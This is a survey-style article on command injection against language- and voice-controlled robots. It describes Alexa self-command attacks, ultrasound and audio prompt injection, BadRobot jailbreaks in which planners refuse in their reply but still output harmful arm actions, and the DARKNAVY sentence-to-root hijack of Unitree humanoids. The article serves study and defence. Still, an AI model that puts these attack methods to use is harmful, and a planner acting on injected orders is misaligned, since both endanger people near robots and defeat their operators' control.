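# Machine-to-machine command injection in fleets of voice- and language-controlled robots

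## How robots take commands, and how another machine can give them

Machine-to-machine command injection is an attack, or sometimes an accident, in which one machine gives a robot an order that no authorised person gave, and the robot carries it out. The order may arrive as speech from a loudspeaker, as words on a sign, as a radio signal or as a message from another robot. Programs that obey the wrong party are an old problem in computer security. A newer development is the use of language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn a person's words into a robot's movements. The problem is likely to be worst in a mixed fleet, a group of robots from different makers or owners that work in the same place and exchange messages. For example, a warehouse might have one firm's forklifts, another firm's cleaning machines and a courier's delivery robots, with nobody on the site controlling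 all of their software.

Any path by which an order can reach a robot is a command channel. The microphone is the easiest one to picture.

### One order, from microphone to motor

Suppose a warehouse worker says "take this box to bay 2" to a wheeled robot with an arm. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar physical robot, a Toyota machine that their student team enters in a contest for household robots. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (Singh and Makhabel, 2026) tests a small voice-controlled walker only in a simulator, but gives figures for every stage.

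The robot first has to notice that someone is speaking. Singh and Makhabel's software starts recording when the sound passes a loudness threshold and stops after 0.8 seconds of quiet, or after five seconds at most. The software applies no other test at the microphone, so a radio can trigger a recording just as a person can.

A speech recogniser then turns the recording into text, and some designs check the result before accepting it as a command. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that assembles a block puzzle and takes spoken commands in Korean, including start, stop and retry. The arm's software accepts a command only if the recogniser's confidence is above 0.9 and the text is within two single-character changes of a phrase on its list. This is a sensible guard against mishearing, and the reported recognition accuracy is 94%. But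 the software does not check who spoke, so a clear command played through a loudspeaker would probably pass.

The text goes next to the planner, the language model that turns an instruction and sensor reports into actions. Fumoto and colleagues give their planner a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings, the user's command and a list of 12 predefined skills to choose from and combine. For a request to fetch a cup from a desk, the plan is to move, find the object and grasp it. The plan for the box order would be similar, with another move and a way to put the box down at the end. "Bay 2" would have to be a name on the robot's map, where the team stores the labels and outlines of rooms and furniture. This stage therefore checks, at most, whether the request breaks down into skills the robot has and places it knows.

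The planner's answer is still text, so a small program has to convert it into an action label that the rest of the robot can use. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), the label is "move" or "rotate", with a distance or angle and a speed. If ChatGPT replies in a form the program does not expect, no command goes out. Singh and Makhabel's model outputs only three numbers, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025), the model writes program code for industrial robots, which is more flexible but much harder to screen with a simple format check.

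The last step is the motor command. Singh and Makhabel's walking controller reads the three numbers 50 times a second and works out target positions for 14 joints. It works the same way whether the numbers came from a voice, a keyboard or a navigation program. They rightly count this as an engineering advantage, because they can replace any part of the system without retraining the walk. It also means that any program able to write those three numbers can make the robot walk without using the microphone or the language model.

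In the simulated walker, speech capture succeeded 93% of the time, transcription 90% and the planner's parsing 88%. Their product is about 74%, close to the 73% that Singh and Makhabel report for the whole voice path. These rates measure whether the robot understood the order correctly, and none of the checks described so far identifies who gave it.

A designer can add a stricter check before the robot moves. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) produces its plan in symbolic form before acting, so that a logic program or a person can inspect it. Such a check could stop a forbidden action, but it would probably allow an ordinary trip to the wrong bay unless it also took into account where the order came from.

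### The other command channels

Many robots pass the transcript and the action label between stages using ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), widely used software that lets programs publish messages on named topics for other programs to receive. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, the speech program publishes its transcript this way, and in *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation*, a topic carries the movement command itself. Depending on the ROS 2 security settings, another machine on the network may also be able to publish to these topics. Its command then enters partway through the process and bypasses every check at the microphone.

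The camera is also a channel for commands. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a feedback loop in which the robot's sensors send the result of each action back to the planner. The model that reads the orders therefore also receives a steady stream of information from the surroundings. If the robot can read text, this includes the words on a wall sign.

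Robots also take commands through channels that need not carry language: the Bluetooth link an owner uses to set up a new robot, the handheld radio remote, and the cloud broker, a server that relays messages between robots, phones and the maker's services. Robots in a fleet also message one another directly to divide work or request space in an aisle.

When the planner runs in the cloud, an attacker can also interfere with its connection to the robot. Huang and colleagues describe work by Shaikh and colleagues on an attacker who sits between the robot and the model. This attacker can alter the sensor data sent to the model, or replace the model's answer before it reaches the robot. The model's safety training does not protect against a replaced answer. For example, the model may output a stop command for a cleaning robot, but the robot receives a command to continue.

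*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes from more than 500 papers that each ability a designer adds to a machine also adds something to attack. An attacker can fool a face-recognition door lock only through what it senses. A robot with a planner, an arm, a memory and software tools gives an attacker far more openings, and an error in what it senses can carry through to its actions.

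### Three faults that look alike in the news

If the box ends up in bay 7, at least three distinct faults could be the cause, and they need different repairs. A headline might describe any of them as a robot being hijacked or hacked.

The simplest case is a genuine command from the wrong sender. A courier's robot rolls past, and its loudspeaker plays an order to take the box to bay 7. The listening robot's recogniser transcribes the order correctly, its planner makes a good plan and its motors carry it out. No part of the software has malfunctioned, but none of it checked where the order came from. An attacker who replaces the cloud model's answer with another belongs here too, since the robot receives a well-formed command from an unauthorised sender.

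Prompt injection is a different fault, in which a language model receives text or speech as material to process but follows it as an order. For example, a robot photographs a box to find its label, and its planner acts on an instruction that somebody has printed there.

Writers usually divide prompt injection into direct and indirect, but they don't all define the two the same way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies an injection by who carries it out. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the model's own user. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) classifies an injection by the channel it comes through. In a direct injection, the attacker tampers with the task instruction itself, for instance through a compromised task queue. In an indirect injection, the instruction is unchanged and the hostile text enters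 through the robot's perception, from a notice, a label or a sign. An outsider who corrupts the task queue is therefore a direct attacker under the channel definition but appears to be an indirect one under NIST's. For robots, the channel definition seems more useful because it identifies the part of the system that needs guarding.

Software command injection does not require a language model. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that build an operating-system command partly from outside input without neutralising characters that have a special meaning in such commands. For example, a program may expect the name of a bay but receive a name that contains a further command, which the operating system then runs. If the program has root access, which is full control of the operating system, the attacker's command has it too.

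MITRE's *CWE-1427* classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection and rates the effectiveness of cleaning up the user's input as "high". In December 2025 David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that such comparisons are dangerous. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a programmer can pass a user's text to the database in a way that guarantees it will never be treated as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between an order and a quotation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. NIST likewise finds that current mitigations do not fully protect against every technique, and suggests that designers assume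 injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. David C and NIST have the better case, and MITRE's rating looks optimistic.

The faults can also combine. If a planner writes code that the robot runs, an injected sentence may become a program running on the robot. MITRE's entry on prompt injection mentions this possibility.

### Authentication, authorization and provenance

Authentication means checking who sent a message. NIST's glossary defines it as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so it applies to machines as well as people. In the warehouse, the dispatcher's tablet might attach a digital signature to each order, and the robot would check that signature against the tablet's registered key before moving. An order that names the dispatcher as its sender but has no valid signature would fail this check.

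Authentication alone does not stop a replay attack, in which an attacker resends a genuine old message so that the robot obeys it again. The old message still has a valid signature, so the robot also needs a way to check that the message is fresh.

Authorization means checking whether that sender may give this order to this robot. The dispatcher's tablet may send boxes to any bay, but it may not raise the robot's speed limit, which is the maintenance engineer's job. If the tablet sends a command to raise the limit, the robot should reject it even though it recognises the tablet.

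Provenance is a record of where an instruction came from and who or what passed it on. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines it for data in general as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. If the robot receives the order to bay 2 from a forklift, a useful record would show that the shift supervisor gave the order, the dispatch server assigned it and the forklift passed it on. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of teams of language-model programs, sets a demanding standard under which a checker should be able to use cryptography to trace the authority at every step back to a person who granted it.

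### The confused deputy

A machine can correctly identify the sender of a command, have every permission it needs, and still do the wrong thing. This is usually called the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from a story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the computing firm Tymshare that had permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could collect usage statistics. The firm's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

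The user could not have done this alone. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for each file. Hardy favours fixing this with a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would include a token for the output file with the request, and a user without access to the billing records would have no token for them.

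*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource that the party may use. A confused deputy occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R,

and the agent uses the target on the user's behalf. For a robot example, take a forklift that may open the loading door and a courier's robot that may not. The courier's robot asks the forklift to open the door, and the forklift does. The forklift may have authenticated the courier's robot flawlessly. Its mistake was to apply its own permissions to somebody else's request.

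Prompt injection produces the same result in another way, because a planner with many permissions follows text on a sign that has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but a planner that reads orders and signs as one stream of text will, according to David C, always carry some of this risk. David C therefore puts more weight on fixed rules outside the model that limit what it can do, and recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's material, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A planner that has just read a stranger's sign would then have no more right to open the loading door than the stranger.

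### What kind of machine is sending

How much these checks help depends on which machine is sending the command. An outside device, such as a loudspeaker, a stranger's phone or a passing robot from another firm, has no credentials for the fleet. Authentication should stop it on any channel that uses authentication, but plain speech usually doesn't.

A compromised robot, one that belongs to the fleet but whose software or inputs an attacker controls, is harder to deal with. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) examines teams in which one such robot steers the others through their ordinary coordination messages. If the attacker controls the robot's software, its messages carry valid signatures because the robot signs them with its own key. The fleet therefore has to rely on authorization, letting each robot give only the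 orders its job requires.

The third possibility is that an uncompromised robot passes on a bad instruction. A cleaning robot reads an attacker's sign, its planner mistakes the words for a warehouse rule, and it sends the rule to the forklifts. Nobody has broken into the cleaning robot, its key is genuine, and it may well have permission to report rules and hazards. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where an agent whose own standing instructions are intact forwards a forged claim of authority to the agents after it. The relevant check is provenance, which works only if the record traces the instruction back to the sign, because a record that starts with the cleaning robot makes the message look legitimate.

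### Questions to put to each case

The published cases range from spoken commands to Bluetooth flaws to simulated kitchens, and nearly any of them could be described as one robot hijacking another. Four questions help distinguish them.

- Who could send the order? Anyone within earshot is a much larger group than anyone who already controls a robot in the fleet.
- What did the robot check? It may have checked the wording, the sender, the sender's permissions or the origin of the instruction, and quite possibly only the wording.
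- What could the order reach? A planner with 12 skills can misuse those 12 skills. An attacker with root access can replace the planner.
- What did anyone actually test? A physical robot that moved is stronger evidence than a simulated one, and a press account of a stage demonstration may leave out the conditions that made it work. Success rates need the same care, because some studies count whole trials and others count single actions.

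## Voice commands played by machines

The simplest way for one machine to command another by voice is to play a recording. In the best-documented early case, a machine commanded itself through its own loudspeaker and microphone.

### An Echo that obeyed itself

In *Alexa Versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker play audio files containing spoken commands. The Echo's microphone picked up the commands, and its voice assistant, Alexa, carried them out. Many earlier attacks needed a loudspeaker controlled by the attacker near the victim's device, but this one used the Echo's own loudspeaker. All tests used physical devices.

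An attacker could play audio through the Echo in two ways. One was to connect a phone or laptop within Bluetooth range, as if to play music, which needed no PIN. The other was to publish an Alexa app that plays an internet radio station. This worked at any distance and on many devices at once, but a user had to open the app first, and such apps were available only in the United States.

Commands in an audio clip played by an ordinary Alexa app mostly failed, because the Echo paused the clip as soon as it detected its wake word, the word that makes it start listening for a command. When the audio came over Bluetooth or radio, the Echo only turned the volume down, so the rest of the command could still reach the microphone. Pausing Bluetooth and radio audio too would presumably have stopped most of the attack.

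The lower volume made long commands unreliable. Esposito and colleagues generated seven commands in ten synthetic voices, and the command to dial a phone number never worked, even in the three best voices. They then found a second flaw, which they call Full Volume, that kept the volume from dropping after the wake word. It worked only over Bluetooth, and it doubled the recognition rate on average.

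The paper's best-known figure, that the Echo correctly executed 99% of the commands, depends on this second flaw and on where the Echo stood. It applies when at least two obstacles were between 1.5 and 8 centimetres from the device and reflected its sound back to the microphone. In the other positions the average was above 50%. The figure also seems to depend on a well-chosen voice, since with one of the three best voices the Echo never dialled a number, even among nearby obstacles. These conditions are realistic. Of 18 Echo owners whom Esposito and colleagues surveyed, ten kept the device in a similarly cluttered spot, and an attacker can pick the best recording in advance.

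When the attack used the second flaw, the Echo switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9 and called the right phone number in 11 of 15. It also placed all five Amazon orders, one for the wrong product. Alexa sometimes asked for confirmation before acting, but this didn't prevent the attack, because the recording could include a "yes".

The team also tried the attack in three households, where they replaced each family's Echo with their own without saying beforehand exactly what they were testing. In all three, they connected to it unnoticed, taking 25 seconds on average. They could later reconnect and give commands from outside the house, through one or two walls and from three to eight metres away. People in the same room always heard the commands, but nobody heard them from a non-adjacent room. The attack's main weakness was therefore its noise, which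 matters less in an empty building.

In another test, a hostile Alexa app posed as Alexa itself and captured all 41 of the participants' requests. All the participants noticed the slow replies and blamed a bug. One person restarted the device, and the others kept talking to it.

Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. The fixes were still pending that November. In March 2022 Amazon told the news site Threatpost that it had fixed the remote version, in which an app used long silences to keep itself running, and that it monitors published apps for malicious behaviour. *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves*, an article in Tom's Guide, adds that radio stations can no longer deliver the commands. It is less clear whether the Bluetooth route still works. The article implies that the patches blocked it too,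 because it relied on Alexa apps, but the route that Esposito and colleagues describe needed no app, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention Bluetooth.

### Commands that nobody hears

Attacks on voice assistants have shown that a microphone can accept a command that no person speaks or hears. DolphinAttack (2017), by Guoming Zhang and colleagues, carried speech on ultrasound, which people can't hear but which a microphone's imperfections turn back into a usable voice signal. Light Commands (2020), by Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues, aimed light of varying brightness at the microphone opening and injected commands from more than 100 metres away. NUIT (2023) showed how to attack a victim's microphone through their own speaker, using near-ultrasound.

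More recent work targets the language model instead of the microphone. Some newer models take in sound directly, without first transcribing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings in ways that sounded like the natural echo of a room. Their attacker is a third party who can neither see nor change what the user asks for. Across 13 models, the attacks succeeded on average 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the kind of misbehaviour they were meant to cause. They also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run unauthorised searches, download files and email out user information.

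Two conditions limit how far this attack applies to robots. The attacker needs access to the internals of the model or a close variant, although many makers publish theirs. The hostile sound also arrives in audio that the agent is processing for the user, such as a meeting recording or an online video. When a robot instead overhears a loudspeaker across a loading bay, distance, noise and the room's acoustics distort the signal.

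### From speakers to robot arms

An Echo can do physical harm only through the devices its owner has connected to it. In *BadRobot*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on a voice-controlled robot arm. The attacker has no special access and tries to get the robot to do something harmful by speaking to it as any user might.

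The attacks took three forms. One put the harmful request inside a role-play, and another rephrased it as steps that sounded innocent. The third exploited a mismatch between two fields in the planner's output, one for the spoken reply and one for the action. Sometimes the model refused in the reply but still filled in the action. The robot's control software used only the action field, so the arm could move despite the refusal.

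Zhang and colleagues first tested planners on 277 harmful requests, without a robot. With GPT-4-turbo as the planner, plain requests led to a harmful action 25% of the time. The role-play raised this to 83%, the mismatch to 66% and the rephrasing to 65%. Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, led to harmful actions only 1% to 14% of the time, less often than plain requests. The model might accept the harmful request but stop responding as a robot's planner, producing offensive text and no action.

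The team then attacked existing robot-planning systems in simulators. Against one system, Code as Policies, the attacks raised the success rate by an average of 60 percentage points over plain requests.

The physical tests used two six-jointed arms, a UR3e from Universal Robots and a myCobot from Elephant Robotics. A speech recogniser passed spoken commands to GPT-4-turbo. Each attack had 35 trials, five for each of seven categories of harm. The arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57% of trials on average (equivalent to 24 of 35), compared with 22.85% (eight of 35) for plain requests.

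*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can accept a harmful request without producing a workable plan, and that a robot may be unable to execute a plan that does work. Studies that count every failure to refuse as a physical success therefore overstate the danger. The arm trials avoid this problem because they count executed actions, and their success rate is not far below the rates without a robot. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, though, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current planners.

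Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses on a smaller model, and neither helped much. Checking that the model's reply matched its action cut the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21%, but that of the role-play attack only from 40% to 34%. Further training on simulated physical experience helped against the rephrasing attack but made the other two slightly more successful.

The same survey classes BadRobot as an attack through the authorised user's channel, which is the main reason to be careful about applying its results to fleets. The attacker is someone the robot is supposed to obey, making a request it should refuse. A loudspeaker could presumably deliver the same words, but the BadRobot study didn't test whether it matters who or what is speaking. In a warehouse the attack might be easier, since an order to take a box to the wrong bay doesn't look harmful.

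Researchers have since tried spoken attacks on other kinds of robot. The security group DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid by voice, and *RIPA* (2026) includes audio tests on a robot that runs ROS 2.

### Talking over the user

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examines an attack in which hostile audio plays while the real user is speaking, which is less conspicuous than a machine giving an order in a quiet room. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can only make sounds nearby.

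Their benchmark has 2,160 attack samples in three families. Some samples use sound at or beyond the limit of human hearing. Others distort the speech until it resembles background noise, and the rest are audible but hard for a bystander to follow because they are very fast, in dialect or in a foreign language. The researchers mixed these with ordinary requests and played the result to 11 agents, each an audio-capable model with access to simulated tools. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's response and record of tool use showed that it had followed the hostile instruction, and they used another language model to help judge this.

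Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro, at an average rate of 69.10%. The average across all 11 agents was 49.37%, and the lowest was 26.95%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That low rate does not make Flash-Lite the safest choice, because it completed only 42% of ordinary requests with no attack under way, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. It may have missed many of the hostile instructions for the same reason it missed the user's. Liu and colleagues use the term "capability paradox" for this pattern, in which a model that is better at picking words out of noise also picks out words the user never said.

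The type of sound affected the success rate more than the model did. Commands sent as DolphinAttack-style ultrasound succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 72% for commands in a foreign language and 6% for whispered ones. Precise timing didn't seem necessary, because success held steady or rose as more of the hostile audio overlapped the user's speech. But when the overlap was above 75%, agents often completed fewer than a fifth of the user's genuine requests, which might alert the user that something was wrong.

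These were mostly sandboxed software agents, not robots, and a recorded tool call doesn't prove that a real product would have completed the action. The study's physical tests are smaller but more informative on this point. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% with the source directly in front of the microphone to 28% with the source at a right angle to it. On a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time in trials with 20 volunteers, who rarely noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone sent its user's live location to the attacker. The phone result is the better guide for ultrasound because the attack depends on how a particular microphone behaves.

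Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark on newer models. The closest study is *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026). It tested four voice systems, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on tasks where tone of voice mattered as well as the words, but it did not test injection. All four systems acted on the words alone. The examples in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* include approving wire transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices. A designer should therefore not count on such a model to flag an order as suspicious because it sounds strange.

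### Checking the voice

The obvious defence is speaker verification, which compares a voice with samples that the user recorded earlier. When Esposito and colleagues did their work, Alexa already offered voice training but did not use it to restrict actions. They attribute this choice to the known ways of fooling speaker verification. Liu and colleagues add that many devices serve visitors or changing groups of users, which makes it hard to enrol everyone's voice.

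Error rates that look small can also add up on a busy site. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a robot's speaker check wrongly accepts 1% of unauthorised voices, and the robot overhears 200 unauthorised utterances a day that could pass for commands. The expected number of wrongly accepted commands is

200 × 0.01 = 2 per day.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a given day is about 87%. Reducing errors to one a month would require an error rate of about 1 in 6,000. These figures assume there is no attacker. Someone who plays a recording or clone of an authorised voice should get past the check far more often than a random passer-by.

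A speaker check can also mislead when it identifies the speaker correctly. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the attacker compromises the speech-recognition model so that it adds an instruction to the transcript whenever a chosen person speaks. In a bank-transfer scenario using two minutes of recordings of the actor Judi Dench, all four software agents tested made harmful transfers. A speaker check would correctly report that Dench had spoken, although she never gave the order.

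Another approach is to detect whether the sound came from a person. Esposito and colleagues suggest looking for low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices don't, or adding a sensor for the airflow of a speaking mouth. Detectors of synthetic speech are another option, but playing the speech through a loudspeaker can defeat them. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) re-recorded artificial speech using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, and found that this effectively disguised it as genuine. This is a serious problem for robots, because any synthetic command that reaches one through the air has come from a loudspeaker.

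*ReplayFactor* (November 2026) takes a more promising approach by checking separately whether a human or a machine produced the speech and whether a loudspeaker played it. The detector separates the resulting four classes well overall, but still has some trouble distinguishing human from synthetic speech after playback. This doesn't matter for a robot that takes orders only from people standing in front of it, since it should reject all speech played through a loudspeaker. Such a robot would also reject a supervisor's orders over the public address system. Different loudspeakers and recording devices distort sound differently, so the detector would need testing on the robot's own microphones.

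A spoken confirmation is easy to add, but it uses the same channel that the attacker already controls, as the Echo tests showed. A button on the robot or a prompt on the dispatcher's tablet would be much better, because a recording can't operate either. Confirming orders this way makes voice control less convenient, so it probably makes sense only for consequential orders.

Liu and colleagues built their own defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It splits the incoming sound into two tracks, one for the main speaker and one for everything else. It then compares the voices on the two tracks and transcribes the weaker track to check for meaningful speech. CADV blocks the input only if the weaker track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and could be an instruction. It doesn't need advance recordings of the user's voice. In the best case it detected 96% of attacks,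 but some attacks still got through fairly often.

| Injected audio | Attack success without CADV | Attack success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency sound | 71% | 2% |
| Pulsed sound | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| DolphinAttack-style ultrasound | 82% | 34% |

False alarms depended heavily on background noise. When the researchers added recorded noise to harmless requests, CADV wrongly blocked none of 200 with noise from a station, 1.5% with noise from a park, 14% with noise from a cafeteria, and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. They did not test warehouse noise, but a warehouse during a shift change probably sounds more like the cafeteria than the park.

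CADV's reliance on detecting a second, different voice is a bigger weakness for robots than for phones. CADV is less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice. If the courier's robot speaks while nobody else is talking, there may be no second voice to compare, and CADV could treat the robot as the user.

### When robots may speak to each other

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's voice is "the sole root of trust". A root of trust is something a system accepts without further proof and uses as the basis for its other checks. This assumption is reasonable for a phone with one owner, but it is hard to interpret in a mixed fleet, where robots might legitimately speak to one another, perhaps because their makers share no network protocol or because people nearby need to follow what is happening.

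Suppose a forklift says aloud that it is about to reverse and asks the courier's robot to wait. A replay detector would correctly report that the request came from a loudspeaker, but that would not be a reason to ignore it. If a worker were talking at the same time, CADV would detect a second voice giving an instruction and would probably block it. Both defences treat a machine's voice as illegitimate, so they lose the signal they depend on if robots are allowed to talk.

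Enrolling the forklift's voice wouldn't solve this, because another robot or a stranger's phone can use the same stock voice. Esposito and colleagues generated their commands with a commercial speech service available to anyone. Such a voice is hardly evidence of identity, weaker even than a human voice, which is already weak evidence.

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice-controlled agents, distinguishes three questions that hearing a command does not answer: where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing this device, and whether the speaker has the authority to give the order. Some speech systems already try to judge whether a person is addressing them. That would help if three robots hear a request meant for one, but it would not establish the command's source or the speaker's authority. Relayed orders are harder still,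 because speech carries no record of where an order originated. When a forklift repeats the shift supervisor's order aloud, the signal no longer contains the supervisor's voice.

A sensible compromise would be to let robots act on speech from other machines only when the action is low-risk. A robot could slow down or stop at another machine's spoken request, since a false request would usually cause only a delay, although a prankster with a loudspeaker might then halt a whole aisle. The robot would need to verify orders to move goods, open doors or change settings through another channel.

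Sound alone is unlikely to provide that proof. Esposito and colleagues' main fix for the Echo is to make it ignore wake words coming from its own loudspeaker. This is feasible because the Echo has a copy of the audio it is playing and can compare it with what its microphone picks up. Robots from different makers could do the same for one another only by sharing what they were saying over an authenticated link, and if they had that link, they could send the command over it instead.

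## The DARKNAVY demonstrations on Unitree humanoids

DARKNAVY, a security research firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree in three demonstrations in 2025. It gave one at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, one in front of a reporter from the news service Yicai, and one in a talk at 39C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg. Press accounts often blend these events, and some add that one hijacked robot went on to hijack another. That claim matters most for a mixed fleet, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the rest.

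### GEEKCon in Shanghai

The fullest account of the contest is second-hand. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes an attack by Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of DARKNAVY on a Unitree humanoid that costs about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). The robot was connected to the internet, and they gained full control of it just by talking to its built-in AI agent. It then took over a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On the researchers' command, one of the hacked robots walked up to a mannequin in the middle of the stage and punched it to the ground, though it is unclear which one.

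The contest's own record is much less detailed than the press account. GEEKCON (2025), in an honour roll reproduced on another website, lists a Special Challenge Award given to Qu and Xu for using "multiple unknown vulnerabilities" to hijack robots remotely. The entry does not mention voice commands, a wireless link or one robot attacking another. These omissions are weak evidence against the press account, because the organisers promise to keep details from third parties until manufacturers have fixed the flaws. But the award does not independently confirm that account either, since DARKNAVY founded and organises GEEKCon.

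### The robot that rushed at a reporter

The demonstration for Yicai provides the best evidence of a physical effect, because the reporter was in the robot's path. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter at Qu's command, swinging its fist. The report, published in English on 17 December, doesn't mention a spoken command or a second robot.

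The prepared attack took a minute to run, but finding the flaws presumably took much longer. Xuangan Xiao, also of DARKNAVY, told Yicai that the team needed an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot from another maker, Deep Robotics.

Xiao described a two-stage hack in which the attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the robot's motors directly. The second stage would explain why the controller stopped working, and it also means that the person holding it can't stop the robot. In an interview with Xinmin Weekly (2025), Xiao pointed out that nobody can run up to a rampaging robot and unplug it, and called for an emergency stop that makes the robot collapse where it stands. Such a stop would have to work independently of the software and radio link that the attacker may already control, so a stop button on the official controller would probably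 not have helped Yicai's reporter.

Xu also told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot at a company, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing robot conference in August. Qiao does not attribute either accident to an attacker. But Landes, in a later retelling titled *When Robots Start Hacking Each Other*, writes that compromised robots are already "causing documented physical injuries to humans". That statement is wrong if it is based on these two accidents.

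### The talk in Hamburg

Qu, Xu and Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at 39C3, the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, on 28 December 2025. Their abstract is the best first-hand source on the voice attack. They write that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to get past the restrictions on the robot's language-model agent and run their own code with root access.

Qu and colleagues combined this with a flaw in the cloud service that manages the robots, which gave them full control of any internet-connected G1, one of Unitree's humanoids, including its live camera video and loudspeaker. Elsewhere in the abstract they extend this to any internet-connected Unitree robot, but the narrower claim seems safer. A spoken sentence works only within earshot, so the cloud flaw greatly increases the number of people who could attack. They do not explain how they used the two flaws together. Presumably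 the cloud flaw let them send the sentence to a distant robot as text.

heise online's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, describes another attack that involves no language model. The G1 normally takes orders from a phone app or from a handheld radio remote that resembles a game controller. The radio link has no encryption and only very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, the team showed that an attacker could control someone else's G1 without ever having touched it or known its pairing password. This is the simplest of the faults described earlier, a well-formed command from the wrong sender.

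The talk also showed a robot punching a dummy, in a demonstration separate from the similar scene at GEEKCon. Unitree sells a cheaper version of the G1, the Air, whose software blocks certain complex movements. Xiao spent two weeks working out how the protected control software operated, and the team then modified it to unlock those movements and add dangerous ones. In the demonstration, a codeword triggered a series of hard punches that the researchers had installed in advance. An attacker with root access could presumably install the same changes, but the demonstration doesn't show that a sentence alone can make an unmodified G1 punch someone.

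### How a sentence could lead to root access

Unitree's Go2 robot dog came with ChatGPT, according to Penn ASSET's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. Heise online reports that the G1 also uses ChatGPT to turn voice commands into actions.

Speech can give an attacker root access only if the model's output can reach the operating system as a command and the program that passes it on runs with root privileges. If both are true, the main remaining obstacle is that the model's training and instructions may lead it to refuse. The BadRobot tests on robot arms showed that rewording a request can often overcome such refusals.

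Neither the abstract nor heise online's report explains how the model's output reached the operating system. The designers may have given the model a tool for running system commands, perhaps for maintenance, in which case the software worked as designed but ran commands for an unauthorized person. Or the program that handled the model's text may have had a software command injection flaw. The fix in the first case is to remove the tool or severely restrict it, and in the second to rewrite the program so that it handles the text only as data. In both cases, the program around the model should run with as few privileges as possible, so that a command that slips through can't replace the software that drives the motors.

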